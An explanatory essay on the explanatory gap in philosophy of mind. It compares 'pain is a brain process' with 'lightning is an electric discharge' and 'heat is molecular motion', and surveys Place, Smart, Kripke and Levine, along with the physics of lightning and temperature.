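# Why consciousness seems harder to understand than lightning: scientific identities and the explanatory gap

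## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers of mind ask what mental states such as pains, beliefs and perceptions are, and how they relate to the body. One long-running dispute concerns statements like "pain is a brain process". That statement has the same form as "lightning is an electric discharge", but people react to the two differently. Hardly anyone who learns that lightning is an electric discharge goes on to ask why the discharge should be lightning. But many people who learn that pain is a brain process still want to know why that process should hurt, even if they accept that it occurs whenever somebody is in pain, or even that it is the pain.

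Philosophers call this puzzle the explanatory gap. An account of the brain does not seem to make clear why a brain state feels the way it does. The gap is in people's understanding, and it may or may not reflect a division in nature. The American philosopher Joseph Levine coined the term in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), where he compared pain with heat. He thought the gap was a problem for the view that pain is physical, but did not disprove it.

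Both of the statements above are identities. To assert an identity is to claim that two terms refer to the same thing, which is a stronger claim than that two things occur together. Smoke accompanies fire, for example, but it is not fire. J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, meant identity in this strict sense for both lightning and sensations. In a passage that the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, Smart compares it to the sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5.

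### Three things that "understanding" can mean

People use the word "understanding" for at least three things: knowing what a term means, knowing that an identity is true, and seeing how it could be true.

A child who can point at a flash in a storm and say "lightning" knows what the word means. People understood words for lightning thousands of years before anyone had heard of electric charge. Knowing that lightning is an electric discharge takes evidence, but the evidence can be someone else's. A pupil who reads this in a reliable textbook knows that it is true, even with no idea what a discharge has to do with a flash. To understand how it could be true, the pupil has to learn a little physics. A current passing through air heats the air until it glows, and the hot air expands with a bang, so a discharge could be what lights up the sky and thunders.

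Anyone who has been hurt knows what "pain" means, and neuroscientists may one day establish exactly which brain process pain is. People who feel the explanatory gap say that even then nobody would see how that process could be pain. An identity is intelligible when people can see how it could be true, as well as having evidence that it is true. It is brute when they accept it on the evidence but nothing makes it intelligible. Much of the dispute is over whether "pain is a brain process" would have to be a brute identity, and whether that would be a problem.

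Both sides can go wrong by confusing what words mean, whether an identity is true, and how it could be true. People can talk about their pains perfectly well while knowing nothing about brains, but this shows only that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, not that pain isn't a brain process. Pointing to a brain scan doesn't resolve the puzzle either. A scan may be evidence that an identity is true, but a person can have plenty of such evidence without seeing how the identity could be true.

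### Meaning, knowledge and necessity

The meaning of an expression is what a competent speaker grasps in using it, and its reference is the thing it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also the dean of the medical school. A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does. The two titles differ in meaning, but they refer to one person. Smart applies this distinction to aches in a passage that appears in *Smart’s defense of the identity theory*. He denies that "ache" means the same as any description of a brain process, and claims only that what people report when they report an ache is in fact a brain process.

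A person knows something a priori when reasoning and a grasp of the concepts are enough, and a posteriori when it also takes observation. Two examples from *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the paper by the British philosopher U. T. Place that made lightning the model for consciousness, show the difference. Anyone who understands the words can tell that a square is an equilateral rectangle, but somebody has to look at a man's table to find out that it is an old packing case. "Lightning is an electric discharge" is a posteriori, and so is "pain is a brain process", if it is true.

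An a priori derivation is reasoning that leads from given facts to a further truth without any new observation. Someone who knows that a table has eight chairs and that six guests have taken one each can work out, without looking, that two are free. Several of the arguments about consciousness depend on whether a perfect reasoner with a complete physical description of the world could work out how pain feels without any new observation.

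Whether a truth is necessary or contingent is a separate question from how people come to know it. A necessary truth, such as that seven is prime, could not have been otherwise, while a contingent one could. It is contingent that the dean is the professor of anatomy, because the school might have appointed someone else. Until about 1970 many philosophers assumed that whatever people have to discover by observation must be contingent. Place accordingly denied that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is a necessary truth. Saul Kripke, an American logician and philosopher, rejected the earlier assumption in the early 1970s. On his account, people had to discover that water is H2O, but given that it is, nothing could have been water without being H2O. Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, applies the point to both water and pain: neither "water = H2O" nor "pain = the firing of C-fibres"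 is known a priori, and each is necessary if it is true. So when older authors call an identity contingent, they often mean what later authors would call a posteriori.

### How a state works and how it feels

A thing's causal role is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Break-ins set off a burglar alarm, for example, and the alarm wakes the neighbours. Similarly, injury typically causes pain, and pain typically makes people wince, complain and pull away. The American philosopher David Lewis held that an experience's causal role is what makes it the experience it is. He described that role as a "syndrome of most typical causes and effects", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the identity theory.

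The phenomenal character of an experience is how it feels to the one who has it, such as what it is like to smell roasting coffee. Philosophers also call these felt properties "qualia". The term is neutral about what the properties are, and many people who think they are physical use it. A phenomenal concept is one that a person uses to think of an experience in terms of how it feels. Someone who walks past a café and thinks "that smell again" is using a phenomenal concept, but a chemist can think of the same experience as the effect of certain molecules on the nose without using one.

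The difference between causal role and phenomenal character makes zombies seem to make sense. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being physically identical to a person but without any experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes a zombie twin who smells roasting coffee and says he loves the smell. His nose, brain and voice work exactly as a person's do, but there is nothing it is like to be him. Few philosophers, if any, think that zombies exist, but they disagree about whether zombies are conceivable and, if so, whether they are possible.

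On a loose reading of "conceivable", almost anything is conceivable. Someone who knows what a circle is may still suppose that its circumference divided by its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers, though mathematicians have proved that it is not. The zombies entry therefore uses a stricter definition, on which a thing is conceivable only if nobody could rule it out a priori. A well-known argument goes from the conceivability of zombies to their possibility, and from there to the conclusion that experience is something over and above the physical. Zombies easily count as conceivable on the loose reading, but it is hard to see why that should make them possible. The stricter definition makes the step to possibility more plausible, but then it is much less obvious that zombies are conceivable.

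### Materialism, dualism and eliminativism

Materialism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical. Some authors prefer the name "physicalism" because physics deals with things that nobody would ordinarily call matter. Materialists do not have to say that talk about minds translates into talk about particles. Nobody could translate the word "tree" into the language of electrons and protons, yet a tree may still be a complicated physical mechanism.

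Dualism is the view that conscious states or their properties are additional to the physical. A dualist would say that a complete list of the physical facts about a person smelling coffee leaves out the smell as the person experiences it. Dualists disagree about whether consciousness affects the body. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind interacts with the brain and helps to move the body, while T. H. Huxley, in the nineteenth century, thought that consciousness has no effect on the body.

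Kripke imagined that God has created the whole physical universe, with every particle in its place, and asked whether God had to do anything more to provide for consciousness. Materialists have to answer no, and dualists answer yes. Much of the appeal of the materialist answer is fairly recent. According to Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, scientists were generally open-minded about special mental forces until the middle of the twentieth century, when a detailed understanding of how neurons work persuaded most of them that no such forces exist. That is a reason to think that the body's movements have physical causes, but it does not explain why some of those causes should feel like something.

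Eliminativism about a mental term is the view that the term, as people commonly understand it, refers to nothing, and that they should give it up or replace it. Similarly, a parent who finds no monster under a child's bed needs to explain only the child's belief in one. Illusionism takes this approach to phenomenal character. Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have it, because introspection, the mind's awareness of its own states, misleads people about what those states are like. An illusionist can agree that people are injured, feel distress and cry out, but denies the special felt quality that seems to be left over when someone has explained all that.

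### What "C-fibre firing" stands for

When philosophers needed an example of a brain state, most chose "the firing of C-fibres". This is not a brain state, because C-fibres are nerve fibres that run from the skin and other tissues towards the spinal cord. *Skin innervation and its in vitro modeling* (Genin, Guerber and colleagues, 2026) describes them as thin fibres without the fatty sheath that speeds up signals in other nerves. They conduct at 0.2 to 2 metres per second and make up about 80 per cent of the skin's sensory nerve supply. Some carry pain, especially the slow, burning kind that follows the first sharp sting. Others signal warmth, itch and gentle stroking, so a C-fibre can fire without any pain.

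Pain can also begin in fibres other than C-fibres. Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors in human hairy skin*, recorded from single nerve fibres in the arms of volunteers. They found sheathed fibres that respond to painful pressure and conduct at nearly 50 metres per second, against about 1 metre per second for C-fibres. When they electrically stimulated one of these fast fibres, the volunteer felt a "sharp-stinging" pain at the spot on the skin it serves. This result comes from a single fibre, but it fits earlier evidence from two patients who had lost the function of their fast fibres and were less sensitive to mechanical pain, although their slower pain fibres still worked.

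None of this affects the philosophical question. In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) advise readers to treat "C-fibres" in philosophical writing as a placeholder for whatever future neuroscience identifies with pain. That is likely to be a pattern of activity across several brain regions. Anyone puzzled that C-fibre firing hurts will be just as puzzled that this pattern does.

### Three answers

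Some philosophers think that once the evidence shows that pain is a brain process, nothing remains to explain, so it is a mistake to demand a further explanation. They argue that if pain and the brain process are one thing, there is no connection between two things to account for. Polger and Sufka mention the possibility that believers in the gap are asking for something unreasonable, but they set it aside and try to meet the demand. Philosophers who reject the demand still need to explain why so many people ask for a further explanation of pain and so few ask for one of lightning.

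Others, both materialists and dualists, think the question persists because mental concepts really do differ from concepts like that of lightning. The materialists hold that a person has two very different ways of thinking about one brain state, and that the difference between the concepts makes one state look like two. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006), David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who rejects materialism, calls this perhaps the most attractive option open to a materialist, but argues that it fails. The materialists have to find a feature of phenomenal concepts that accounts for the gap and can itself be explained physically, and he thinks no feature can do both. The dualists take the difference between the concepts as a sign that phenomenal character is an additional ingredient of the world.

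Eliminativists and illusionists deny that experiences have the phenomenal character that gives rise to the puzzle. If they are right, nobody has to show how a brain process could produce it. They would still need to explain why people are so convinced that their experiences have it, which is a question about beliefs and their causes. Many people find this view incredible, because few things seem more certain to them than that their pains feel like something.

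Some philosophers expect the explanatory gap to close as neuroscience improves, as earlier gaps in chemistry and biology did. They may be right, but they still have to say what would count as closing it. To do that, they too have to compare pain with cases such as heat or water, where people are already satisfied with the scientific explanation.

The sections below test each answer by examining the comparison its defenders rely on. Those who think it is a mistake to demand an explanation cite the case of two names for one man. Materialists who attribute the gap to our concepts cite the word "I", dualists cite heat and water, and eliminativists cite demons.

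## Lightning is an electric discharge

Place and Smart chose lightning as their model because its nature is neither disputed nor puzzling. People knew that lightning was an electric discharge long before they understood how a discharge could light up the sky, so its history also shows how an identity can become intelligible.

### How people found out

By the 1740s experimenters could make sparks by rubbing glass. Several of them suggested that lightning was electrical too, according to Science for the Public's *Lightning as Electricity*, but none could explain how. In November 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning and the "electrical fluid" agreed. Both give light of the same colour, take a crooked path, move fast and travel through metal. Both make a cracking noise, kill animals, melt metal, start fires and leave a smell of sulphur. Franklin also knew that sharp points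 attract electricity, but not whether they attract lightning. He thought they probably did, since the two agreed wherever he could compare them. To find out, he proposed putting up a tall pointed iron rod, insulated from the ground, and checking whether a storm cloud electrified it.

Thomas-François Dalibard, who had translated Franklin into French, put up a rod about 13 metres tall at Marly-la-Ville, north of Paris. A thundercloud passed over on 10 May 1752. Dalibard was away, so Coiffier, a retired soldier he had left in charge, held a wire to the rod and drew sparks from it. The village priest hurried over and did the same. Franklin probably did his kite experiment that June, before he had heard about Marly. The following year, lightning killed the physicist Georg Richmann in St Petersburg while he was trying to make a similar measurement.

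No lightning struck the rod at Marly. The sparks drawn from it showed that thunderclouds carry the same electricity as rubbed glass, but people still had to rely on the resemblances between lightning and sparks to conclude that a flash is this electricity escaping. In 1752 they therefore had good evidence for the identity but only partly understood it. They knew that small sparks shine and crackle, so they could expect a huge one to blaze and thunder. Nobody could explain why sparks shine at all until physicists discovered electrons and worked out the structure of atoms.

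### From the cloud to the thunder

Lightning begins with collisions between pieces of ice in a thundercloud, where rising air carries small ice crystals up past heavier pellets of soft hail. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Lightning?* (2026) compares the effect to socks rubbing on a carpet. Electrons pass from one piece of ice to another, and the ice with extra electrons tends to collect near the bottom of the cloud. The separated charges create an electric field, which pushes on any charge between them or between the cloud and the ground. This is why lightning comes from tall, icy clouds and not from fog.

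Air normally insulates, but it conducts once its atoms have lost some electrons. In a typical strike to the ground, a thin channel of such air, called a leader, grows down from the cloud. It advances in steps of about 50 metres, with a brief pause before each. Any step may fork or change direction slightly, so lightning is crooked and branched. As the leader nears the ground, its charge draws shorter channels up from trees, spires and other tall objects, and it usually joins one of them. That is why lightning strikes tall objects more often than low ones, and why a metal rod on a roof can protect a house.

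When the channels meet, charge flows through the completed path. The electrons nearest the ground move first and those higher up follow, so the bright part of the channel spreads upwards at about a third of the speed of light. This is the return stroke, which produces most of the light people see. Its current typically peaks at about 30,000 amperes, compared with about 10 for an electric kettle. Several return strokes often follow the same channel, roughly a twentieth of a second apart, which people see as flickering.

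The channel is a few centimetres wide, and the current heats the air in it to about 30,000 degrees Celsius, roughly five times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Air that hot glows brightly and expands so fast that it sends out a shock wave, which people hear as thunder. If the current passes through a tree, it can boil the water in the trunk, and the steam splits the wood.

Light from a flash one kilometre away arrives almost instantly, but the sound takes about three seconds. Someone who counts nine seconds between the flash and the thunder is about three kilometres from the nearest part of the channel. The channel may be several kilometres long, so sound from the far end arrives well after sound from the near end. This is why thunder can rumble for many seconds after a discharge that lasted less than a second.

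### How a stroke begins

Physicists still disagree about what starts the discharge. A spark in a laboratory needs a field of roughly 3 million volts per metre. A field that strong drives loose electrons into atoms hard enough to knock out more electrons, which do the same, and the air heats up until it glows. But when researchers sent balloons and rockets into storms, they found much weaker fields. According to Quanta Magazine, the field in a typical thunderstorm reaches a tenth of the strength needed, and the strongest ever measured reached a third.

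Long splinters of ice might start lightning by concentrating the electric field at their tips, but simulations suggest that real ice is not sharp enough. Air hardly slows electrons that travel at nearly the speed of light, and many researchers now suspect that these electrons start lightning. Joseph Dwyer, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, proposed that avalanches of these electrons can set off further avalanches and produce gamma rays, the most energetic kind of light. In July 2023, researchers flew gamma-ray detectors over tropical storms and recorded a flicker that matched Dwyer's calculations.

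In *Photoelectric Effect in Air Explains Lightning Initiation and Terrestrial Gamma Ray Flashes* (2025), Pasko, Celestin and colleagues modelled a compact version of this process. Fast electrons give off X-rays as they pass the nuclei of air atoms. Some of the X-rays travel back to where the avalanche started and knock new electrons out of the air, which start another avalanche. In one example, the process sustains itself across 150 metres of air at sea-level density once the field reaches about 1.1 million volts per metre, well under half of what an ordinary spark needs. Over longer distances, a still weaker field is enough.

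In Penn State's *A bolt is born! Atmospheric events underpinning lightning strikes explained*, Pasko called this the "first precise, quantitative explanation for how lightning initiates in nature". The explanation is still incomplete, because Pasko and colleagues did not model how the burst of electrons turns into a leader. There are also competing results. In the cases calculated in *High-Energy Atmospheric Radiation* (2025), the feedback Dwyer proposed is far too weak to sustain itself. Xuan-Min Shao of Los Alamos National Laboratory studied radio waves from a dozen flashes and found that the first currents ran at a slight angle to the cloud's field. Shao takes this as a sign that showers of particles from space start the discharge.

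Scholten, Cummer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive analysis of lightning Initiation with LOFAR*, used a radio telescope to study how several flashes began. Each started with a faint, positively charged structure less than 0.8 metres wide, which stayed that narrow for more than 100 metres. Later discharges did not follow its path, so it does not seem to have turned into a leader. Avalanches of fast electrons should fill a much wider region, and nobody has fully explained how they could trigger such a narrow structure.

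Researchers still don't know what sets the discharge off. All the proposed answers involve electrons, electric fields, ice or particles from space, and researchers know which measurements would help them choose. This uncertainty is no reason to doubt that lightning is a discharge, or to wonder why a discharge should be lightning.

The open questions about lightning differ from the explanatory gap. People who feel the gap about pain expect it to remain even when neuroscientists know exactly what triggers the relevant brain process and what it does next. They may be wrong. In 1700 nobody could have said what an explanation of lightning would look like either, so we cannot conclude that pain has no explanation just because people cannot imagine one now. But unfinished brain science alone does not explain the gap, because the science of lightning is also unfinished and leaves no such puzzle.

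### Place's argument

Place first compared consciousness with lightning in *The Concept of Heed* (1954). In a sentence reprinted in *Low claim assertions* (1989), he wrote that "consciousness is a process in the brain" faces no greater logical objections than "lightning is a motion of electric charges". He was right to mention motion, because a cloud can be full of charge without producing a flash. Lightning occurs only when the charge moves through the air in a sudden discharge.

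Place developed the comparison in his 1956 paper. He accepted that beliefs and intentions might just be dispositions to behave in certain ways. But he thought sensations and mental images had to be inner processes, and he asked whether this committed him to dualism.

Place's answer depends on two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" gives a definition, whereas "his table is an old packing case" describes what the table consists of. It makes sense to add "and nothing else" to either sentence, but not to "giraffes are tall". Place called the use in the table example the "is" of composition, and he thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" uses "is" in the same way. He suspected that his opponents had assumed that two expressions with unconnected meanings cannot describe one thing. By that reasoning no table could be a packing case, since there is no contradiction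 in owning a table without owning a packing case.

Place also explained why the assumption is tempting. If every table were a packing case, people would come to treat being a packing case as part of what "table" means. So general terms that remain unconnected in meaning usually do apply to different things. Place thought exceptions arise when people can seldom or never make the observations behind both terms at once. A cloud looks like a fleecy white mass from a distance and like many droplets from inside, but someone inside cannot see its shape. The two descriptions therefore stay separate, although the cloud is nothing more than the droplets.

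Clouds are an imperfect comparison for consciousness. A person climbing a hill can watch a cloud get closer until it becomes the mist around them, but attending more closely to a pain never reveals nerve impulses. Place needed an identity whose two sides people check in entirely different ways. Lightning is a better example because people can't see electric charges by looking at a flash, however closely they look.

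Place then asked what justifies treating the two kinds of observation as observations of a single event. Constant correlation is not enough. The tides vary with the moon's phases, but a record of the tides is not a record of those phases. Place proposed that the observations concern one event when the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, immediately explain what ordinary observers report. An electric discharge sends light into people's eyes, which explains why they report a flash. A harbour gauge, by contrast, responds to the sea, which the moon moves.

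This test depends on how direct the explanation is. A discharge also explains why people report thunder, but thunder is a sound wave that the discharge causes. Place can deal with this example because the sound wave comes between the discharge and the report. But a dualist can give the same answer about pain. If a brain process causes a separate pain, and the pain causes the complaint, then the pain comes between the brain process and the complaint. Applying the test to pain therefore requires first deciding whether anything comes between them, which is what materialists and dualists disagree about.

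### The phenomenological fallacy

Place's test requires scientists to use what happens in the brain to explain what people report about their experiences. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had found this baffling. He could follow the physical causes from sunlight entering the eye to electrical disturbances in the brain. But he called the next event, the person seeing a bright disc in a domed sky, "quite inexplicable".

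Place thought Sherrington's argument rested on a mistake he named the phenomenological fallacy. The mistake is to assume that someone who describes how things look is describing objects on a kind of cinema screen inside the head. For instance, a person who stares at something red and then looks at a white wall may see a green patch, called an after-image. Nothing on the wall or in the brain is green, so if the after-image were a green object, it would not be part of the physical world.

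Place denied that there is any such object. He said that someone who reports a green after-image is reporting the sort of experience people normally have when looking at a patch of green light. People learn to describe grass as green before they learn to describe how things look to them, and they borrow the language of objects to talk about their experiences. On this account, physiologists have to explain only why the person's brain enters the kind of state that green light normally causes, and why the person then says that something looks green.

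Place is right that an after-image need not be a green object, just as a dream about a tiger does not require a tiger. But many people who feel the explanatory gap never thought it was one. They want to know why the experience feels the way it does, and they could ask the same about looking at real grass. Place says that people identify the experience by its usual cause, which answers their question only if the experience has no further feature to explain.

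### Black's objection and Smart's reply

In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart used "lightning" to mean the public event in the sky. He distinguished this from the way it looks to an observer, which he treated as a brain state that the lightning causes. Philosophers have similarly distinguished heat from the sensation of heat. Smart also stressed that lightning is the electric discharge itself, not an effect of it in the way that a footprint is an effect of a burglar.

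Smart described lightning as a discharge to the earth from a cloud of "ionized water-molecules", but the charge collects mainly on ice and most flashes never reach the ground. The identity between lightning and electric discharge still holds after these small corrections, and it should hold whatever physicists discover about how a stroke begins.

Smart credited the objection that worried him most to the philosopher Max Black. Even if a pain and a brain process are one event, people know that event in two ways and cannot work out one description from the other, so it seems to have two sets of properties. Venus, for example, is known as the Morning Star because of one property, being visible before sunrise, and as the Evening Star because of another, being visible after sunset. Having two sets of properties is no problem for lightning, which is both a flash and a current, because physicists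 can explain how a current makes a flash. But people seem to recognise pain by how it feels. If that feel is not a physical property, materialists no longer need non-physical events but are left with non-physical properties.

Tartaglia, in *Conceptualising Physical Consciousness*, traces the objection to C. D. Broad. In 1925 Broad pointed out that people can ask whether a movement of molecules is swift or slow, but that this question makes no sense about an awareness of red. Smart told Tartaglia that he had used Broad's passage but credited Black because Black was the first to raise this kind of objection to the theory in public.

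Smart replied that people can report their sensations without mentioning any special property. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image means roughly that something is going on like what goes on when they are awake, have their eyes open and see an orange in good light. Smart called such reports topic-neutral because they leave open whether the "something" is physical. A person who has never heard of neurons can therefore report a brain process, just as a person who has never heard of doctors can truly say that someone is in the room when the doctor is there. Smart (2006) still considered this idea "absolutely vital", since he thought materialists would otherwise be left with non-physical properties.

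Smart acknowledged that his reply works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that they can. But people seem to do this often. Someone may notice that a stranger on the telephone sounds like a friend's brother without being able to say what the voices have in common.

A more serious problem is that almost anything is like almost anything else in some way. For example, a person breathes both when they see an orange and when they don't. So even when they have no after-image, something is going on in them that is like what goes on when they see an orange. Smart has to say which likeness matters. If he says that the two states feel alike, he brings back the property he was trying to avoid.

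Later materialists, including David Armstrong and David Lewis, dealt with this by defining the relevant state by its causal role. It is the state that oranges typically cause, and that typically leads people to sort things by colour and call them orange. This picks out the state without mentioning how it feels. Critics object that people do not recognise their pains in this way. Someone who wakes with toothache knows at once that it hurts, without thinking about what caused the pain or what it will make them do. A defender can answer that people may be responding to a state's causes and effects without thinking about them, much as they do when they recognise voices. Smart's reply therefore shows how a report of pain could be a report of a brain process and nothing more, but not that people know only what such a report states about their pains.

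Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between his view and a dualism on which experiences have no effects. He appealed to simplicity instead, and compared dualism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the earth came into existence about 4000 BC with fossils already in its rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory leaves every detail of every fossil unexplained. Dualists likewise need a great many basic laws, each linking an experience to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, and Smart could not believe in such laws.

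This is a good reason to prefer materialism if materialists leave less unexplained. But if each identity between an experience and a brain process is brute, a dualist can object that Smart has only replaced a long list of unexplained laws with an equally long list of unexplained identities. To answer this, materialists have to show that identities, unlike laws, do not need explaining.

### Tartaglia's revival of Place

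Since the 1990s many materialists have given up Smart's reply. They accept that people think of experiences through phenomenal concepts, and they argue that two unconnected concepts can refer to a single property. Tartaglia thinks this was a mistake. On Tartaglia's reading, Place and Smart believed in sensations but not in phenomenal properties, and Place did call such properties "mythological". If that reading is right, those who originally compared consciousness with lightning also denied the existence of the properties that many people want explained.

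Tartaglia extends Place's diagnosis with the example of someone who shuts their eyes tightly and seems to see a red patch against a black background. If materialism is true, their awareness of the patch is a physical state. It does not follow that the redness is a property of that state, any more than it would if they were looking at a red book. Tartaglia argues that people mistakenly treat the redness they seem to see as a property of their consciousness. Since nothing in the brain is red in that way, they then conclude that the property must be non-physical.

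On this view, phenomenal concepts misrepresent experiences. A child who thinks whales are fish can still think about whales, and will think about them better after correcting the mistake. Tartaglia believes adults can similarly correct their concept of pain. He blames the mistake largely on nearly four centuries of dualist philosophy and denies that it is an illusion built into the mind. That makes him more hopeful than philosophers who think people will always be inclined towards dualism.

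Tartaglia also argues that materialists cannot keep phenomenal concepts as they are. Suppose that pain is C-fibre firing and is also nothing more than a way things appear in introspection. Then C-fibre firing must be a way things appear in introspection. But a scientist can explain what C-fibre firing is without mentioning introspection, and materialists think science describes the real nature of physical things. Tartaglia concludes that materialists should stop thinking of pain as an appearance. Thomas Nagel and Galen Strawson, facing the same conflict, conclude instead that present physical concepts leave something out.

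A materialist can resist both conclusions. A chemist can describe H2O completely without using the everyday concept of water, and perhaps a neuroscientist can likewise describe an appearance completely without using the concept of an appearance. Tartaglia replies that if pain is essentially an appearance, a complete description would have to include that fact. But the description might include it in other terms. Insisting on the introspective concept means inferring a difference between things from a difference between concepts, which Place had warned against.

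### Why lightning stopped being puzzling

Place's point about meaning does not depend on his diagnosis of the fallacy. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" have different meanings, and people check for the two in different ways, yet both terms refer to the same event. The same could be true of "pain" and some description of a brain process. This removes an objection to the identity, but it does not explain how pain could be a brain process.

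Physics made it intelligible that lightning is an electric discharge. People had known lightning as something in the sky that flashes, thunders, kills and starts fires, and physicists showed how a discharge does each of these things. Neuroscientists may one day show in similar detail how a brain process makes people in pain wince, cry out and pull away. For Place and Tartaglia, there would then be nothing left to explain. Those who feel the explanatory gap would reply that they also know pain by how it feels, and that this would remain unexplained, whereas the physics of lightning left out nothing they knew about it.

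## Heat is the motion of molecules

Heat is a harder test than lightning because people know heat by feeling it, much as they know pain, while they know lightning mainly as something that happens in the sky. Physicists have still explained heat. If their explanation leaves nothing out, neuroscientists might be able to explain pain just as fully.

### Molecules, ice and thermometers

"Heat is the motion of molecules" is a loose slogan. Physicists use "heat" for energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one, and they equate temperature, rather than heat, with molecular motion. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) also gives a stricter version, in which one body is hotter than another exactly when its molecules have more kinetic energy on average. Kinetic energy is the energy a thing has because it is moving, and equals half its mass times the square of its speed.

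The link between temperature and motion is easiest to see in a gas. Each molecule that bounces off the wall of a container gives it a tiny push. Faster molecules push harder and come back sooner, so the pressure depends on the square of their speed. *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, gives the equation PV = ⅓Nmv², where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each one and v² the average of their squared speeds. Experiments on gases show that PV also equals NkT, where T is the temperature measured from absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. So ⅓mv² must equal kT, and multiplying both sides by three halves shows that the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½mv², equals (3/2)kT.

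At room temperature (20 degrees Celsius, or about 293 degrees above absolute zero), the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. It therefore takes more than a hundred billion billion molecules to have one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. A nitrogen molecule, the most common kind in air, has that much energy per molecule when it travels at about 510 metres per second, which is faster than sound. Some molecules are much slower and some much faster. They also tumble, and (3/2)kT does not include the energy of that motion. According to BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, the formula works well for gases and reasonably well for liquids and solids.

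Molecular motion explains a lot of what people already knew about hot things. The molecules in a solid vibrate about fixed places, and neighbours resist squeezing more strongly than stretching. As UCF's *Temperature and Heat* explains, molecules with more energy therefore move further apart on average, and the solid expands. Liquids expand too, and the alcohol in a thermometer rises up the tube because it expands more than the glass around it. When the thermometer is put in warm water, the water molecules knock against the glass and pass on energy until the water and the thermometer are equally hot, and then the alcohol stops rising.

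In ice, bonds hold the molecules in a regular lattice. Warming makes the molecules vibrate harder until they break free and slide around one another as water. While the ice melts, its temperature stays at 0°C because the added energy breaks bonds instead of speeding up the molecules.

Hot things also feel hot. Their molecules pass energy to the skin, nerve endings respond, and signals travel to the brain. But we can understand why alcohol rises in a thermometer or ice melts without knowing why those signals feel like warmth.

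### Why true identities are necessary

According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), early identity theorists thought it was contingent both that heat is molecular motion and that pain is a brain process. Kripke argued that they were wrong about both, and then used the comparison with heat against them.

Kripke's argument starts with names. "The US President in 1970" picks out Richard Nixon, but it would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if Humphrey had won the election. The name "Nixon" picks out the same man in either case. Nixon might have lost, and his parents might have given him another name, but nobody else could have been Nixon. Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists.

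He then argues that if x and y are the same thing, they are necessarily the same thing. Everything is necessarily itself, so x is necessarily x. Since x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y, so y is necessarily x too. In symbols, where □ means "necessarily", the argument goes from □(x = x) and x = y to □(x = y).

The dean is the professor of anatomy, but this is still contingent, because neither title is rigid. A rigid term refers to the same object in every possible situation, so if an identity between two rigid terms is true, it could not have been false.

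Kripke argues that "heat" is rigid even though people originally picked heat out by the sensation it gives them, and it might not have given them that sensation. He uses the example of the metre. Suppose someone defines a metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. They can still say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it. The stick fixes which length "one metre" refers to, but "one metre" does not mean "however long that stick is". Similarly, people use a sensation to fix what "heat" refers to, but fires would still have been hot if no creature had ever been able to feel them.

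### Why pain is different

On this account heat is necessarily molecular motion, so Kripke has to explain why it is easy to think that heat might have turned out to be something else. He asks us to imagine creatures whose nerve endings differ from ours, so that light gives them the sensation we get from heat. Kripke says this is a world in which light feels the way heat feels to us, though it is easily mistaken for one in which heat is light. Such a world is possible, and so is one where molecules move and nobody feels warm, but heat is still molecular motion in both. He treats lightning in the same way. A machine could light up the sky with no electric discharge, but it would only be making fake lightning.

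The explanation works because heat is one thing and the sensation of heat is another. Kripke argues that a materialist cannot explain away the corresponding thought about pain, because pain and the sensation of pain are not two things:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid, so if pain is C-fibre firing, it is necessarily so.
2. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without any pain, and for there to be pain without C-fibres.
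3. To explain this away as in the case of heat, a materialist would have to say that people are only imagining C-fibres firing without anyone feeling pain. But if nobody feels pain, there is no pain.
4. So unless there is some other explanation of why it seems possible, it really is possible, and pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke contrasts heat with pain by asking what God had to create to make each. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel this motion as heat takes further work, but heat exists without them. Yet it seems that God could have made C-fibres fire and let creatures feel this as a tickle, as warmth or not at all. If God really could have done that, pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

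Materialists such as Armstrong, who define pain by its causal role, can reply that the same brain state could have existed without playing that role, and so without being a pain. Kripke finds this absurd, because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a mental state. According to Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* (2022), Armstrong also objected that he did not intend his physical descriptions of mental states to be rigid. This does not help much because, as Kripke points out, anyone can give the brain state a rigid name and repeat the argument.

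The last step of the argument is weak, because Kripke shows only that a materialist cannot use the explanation that works for heat. There may be others, such as one based on how people think about their own pains. Kripke says that his considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism", but he admits that they do not prove that materialists have no other reply.

### Levine's version

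Levine agreed with Kripke that heat and pain differ in an important way. He thought the difference lay in what we explain by identifying heat with the motion of molecules and pain with the firing of C-fibres. But he did not think that imagining pain without C-fibres could show that materialism is false, since people can imagine things that are impossible.

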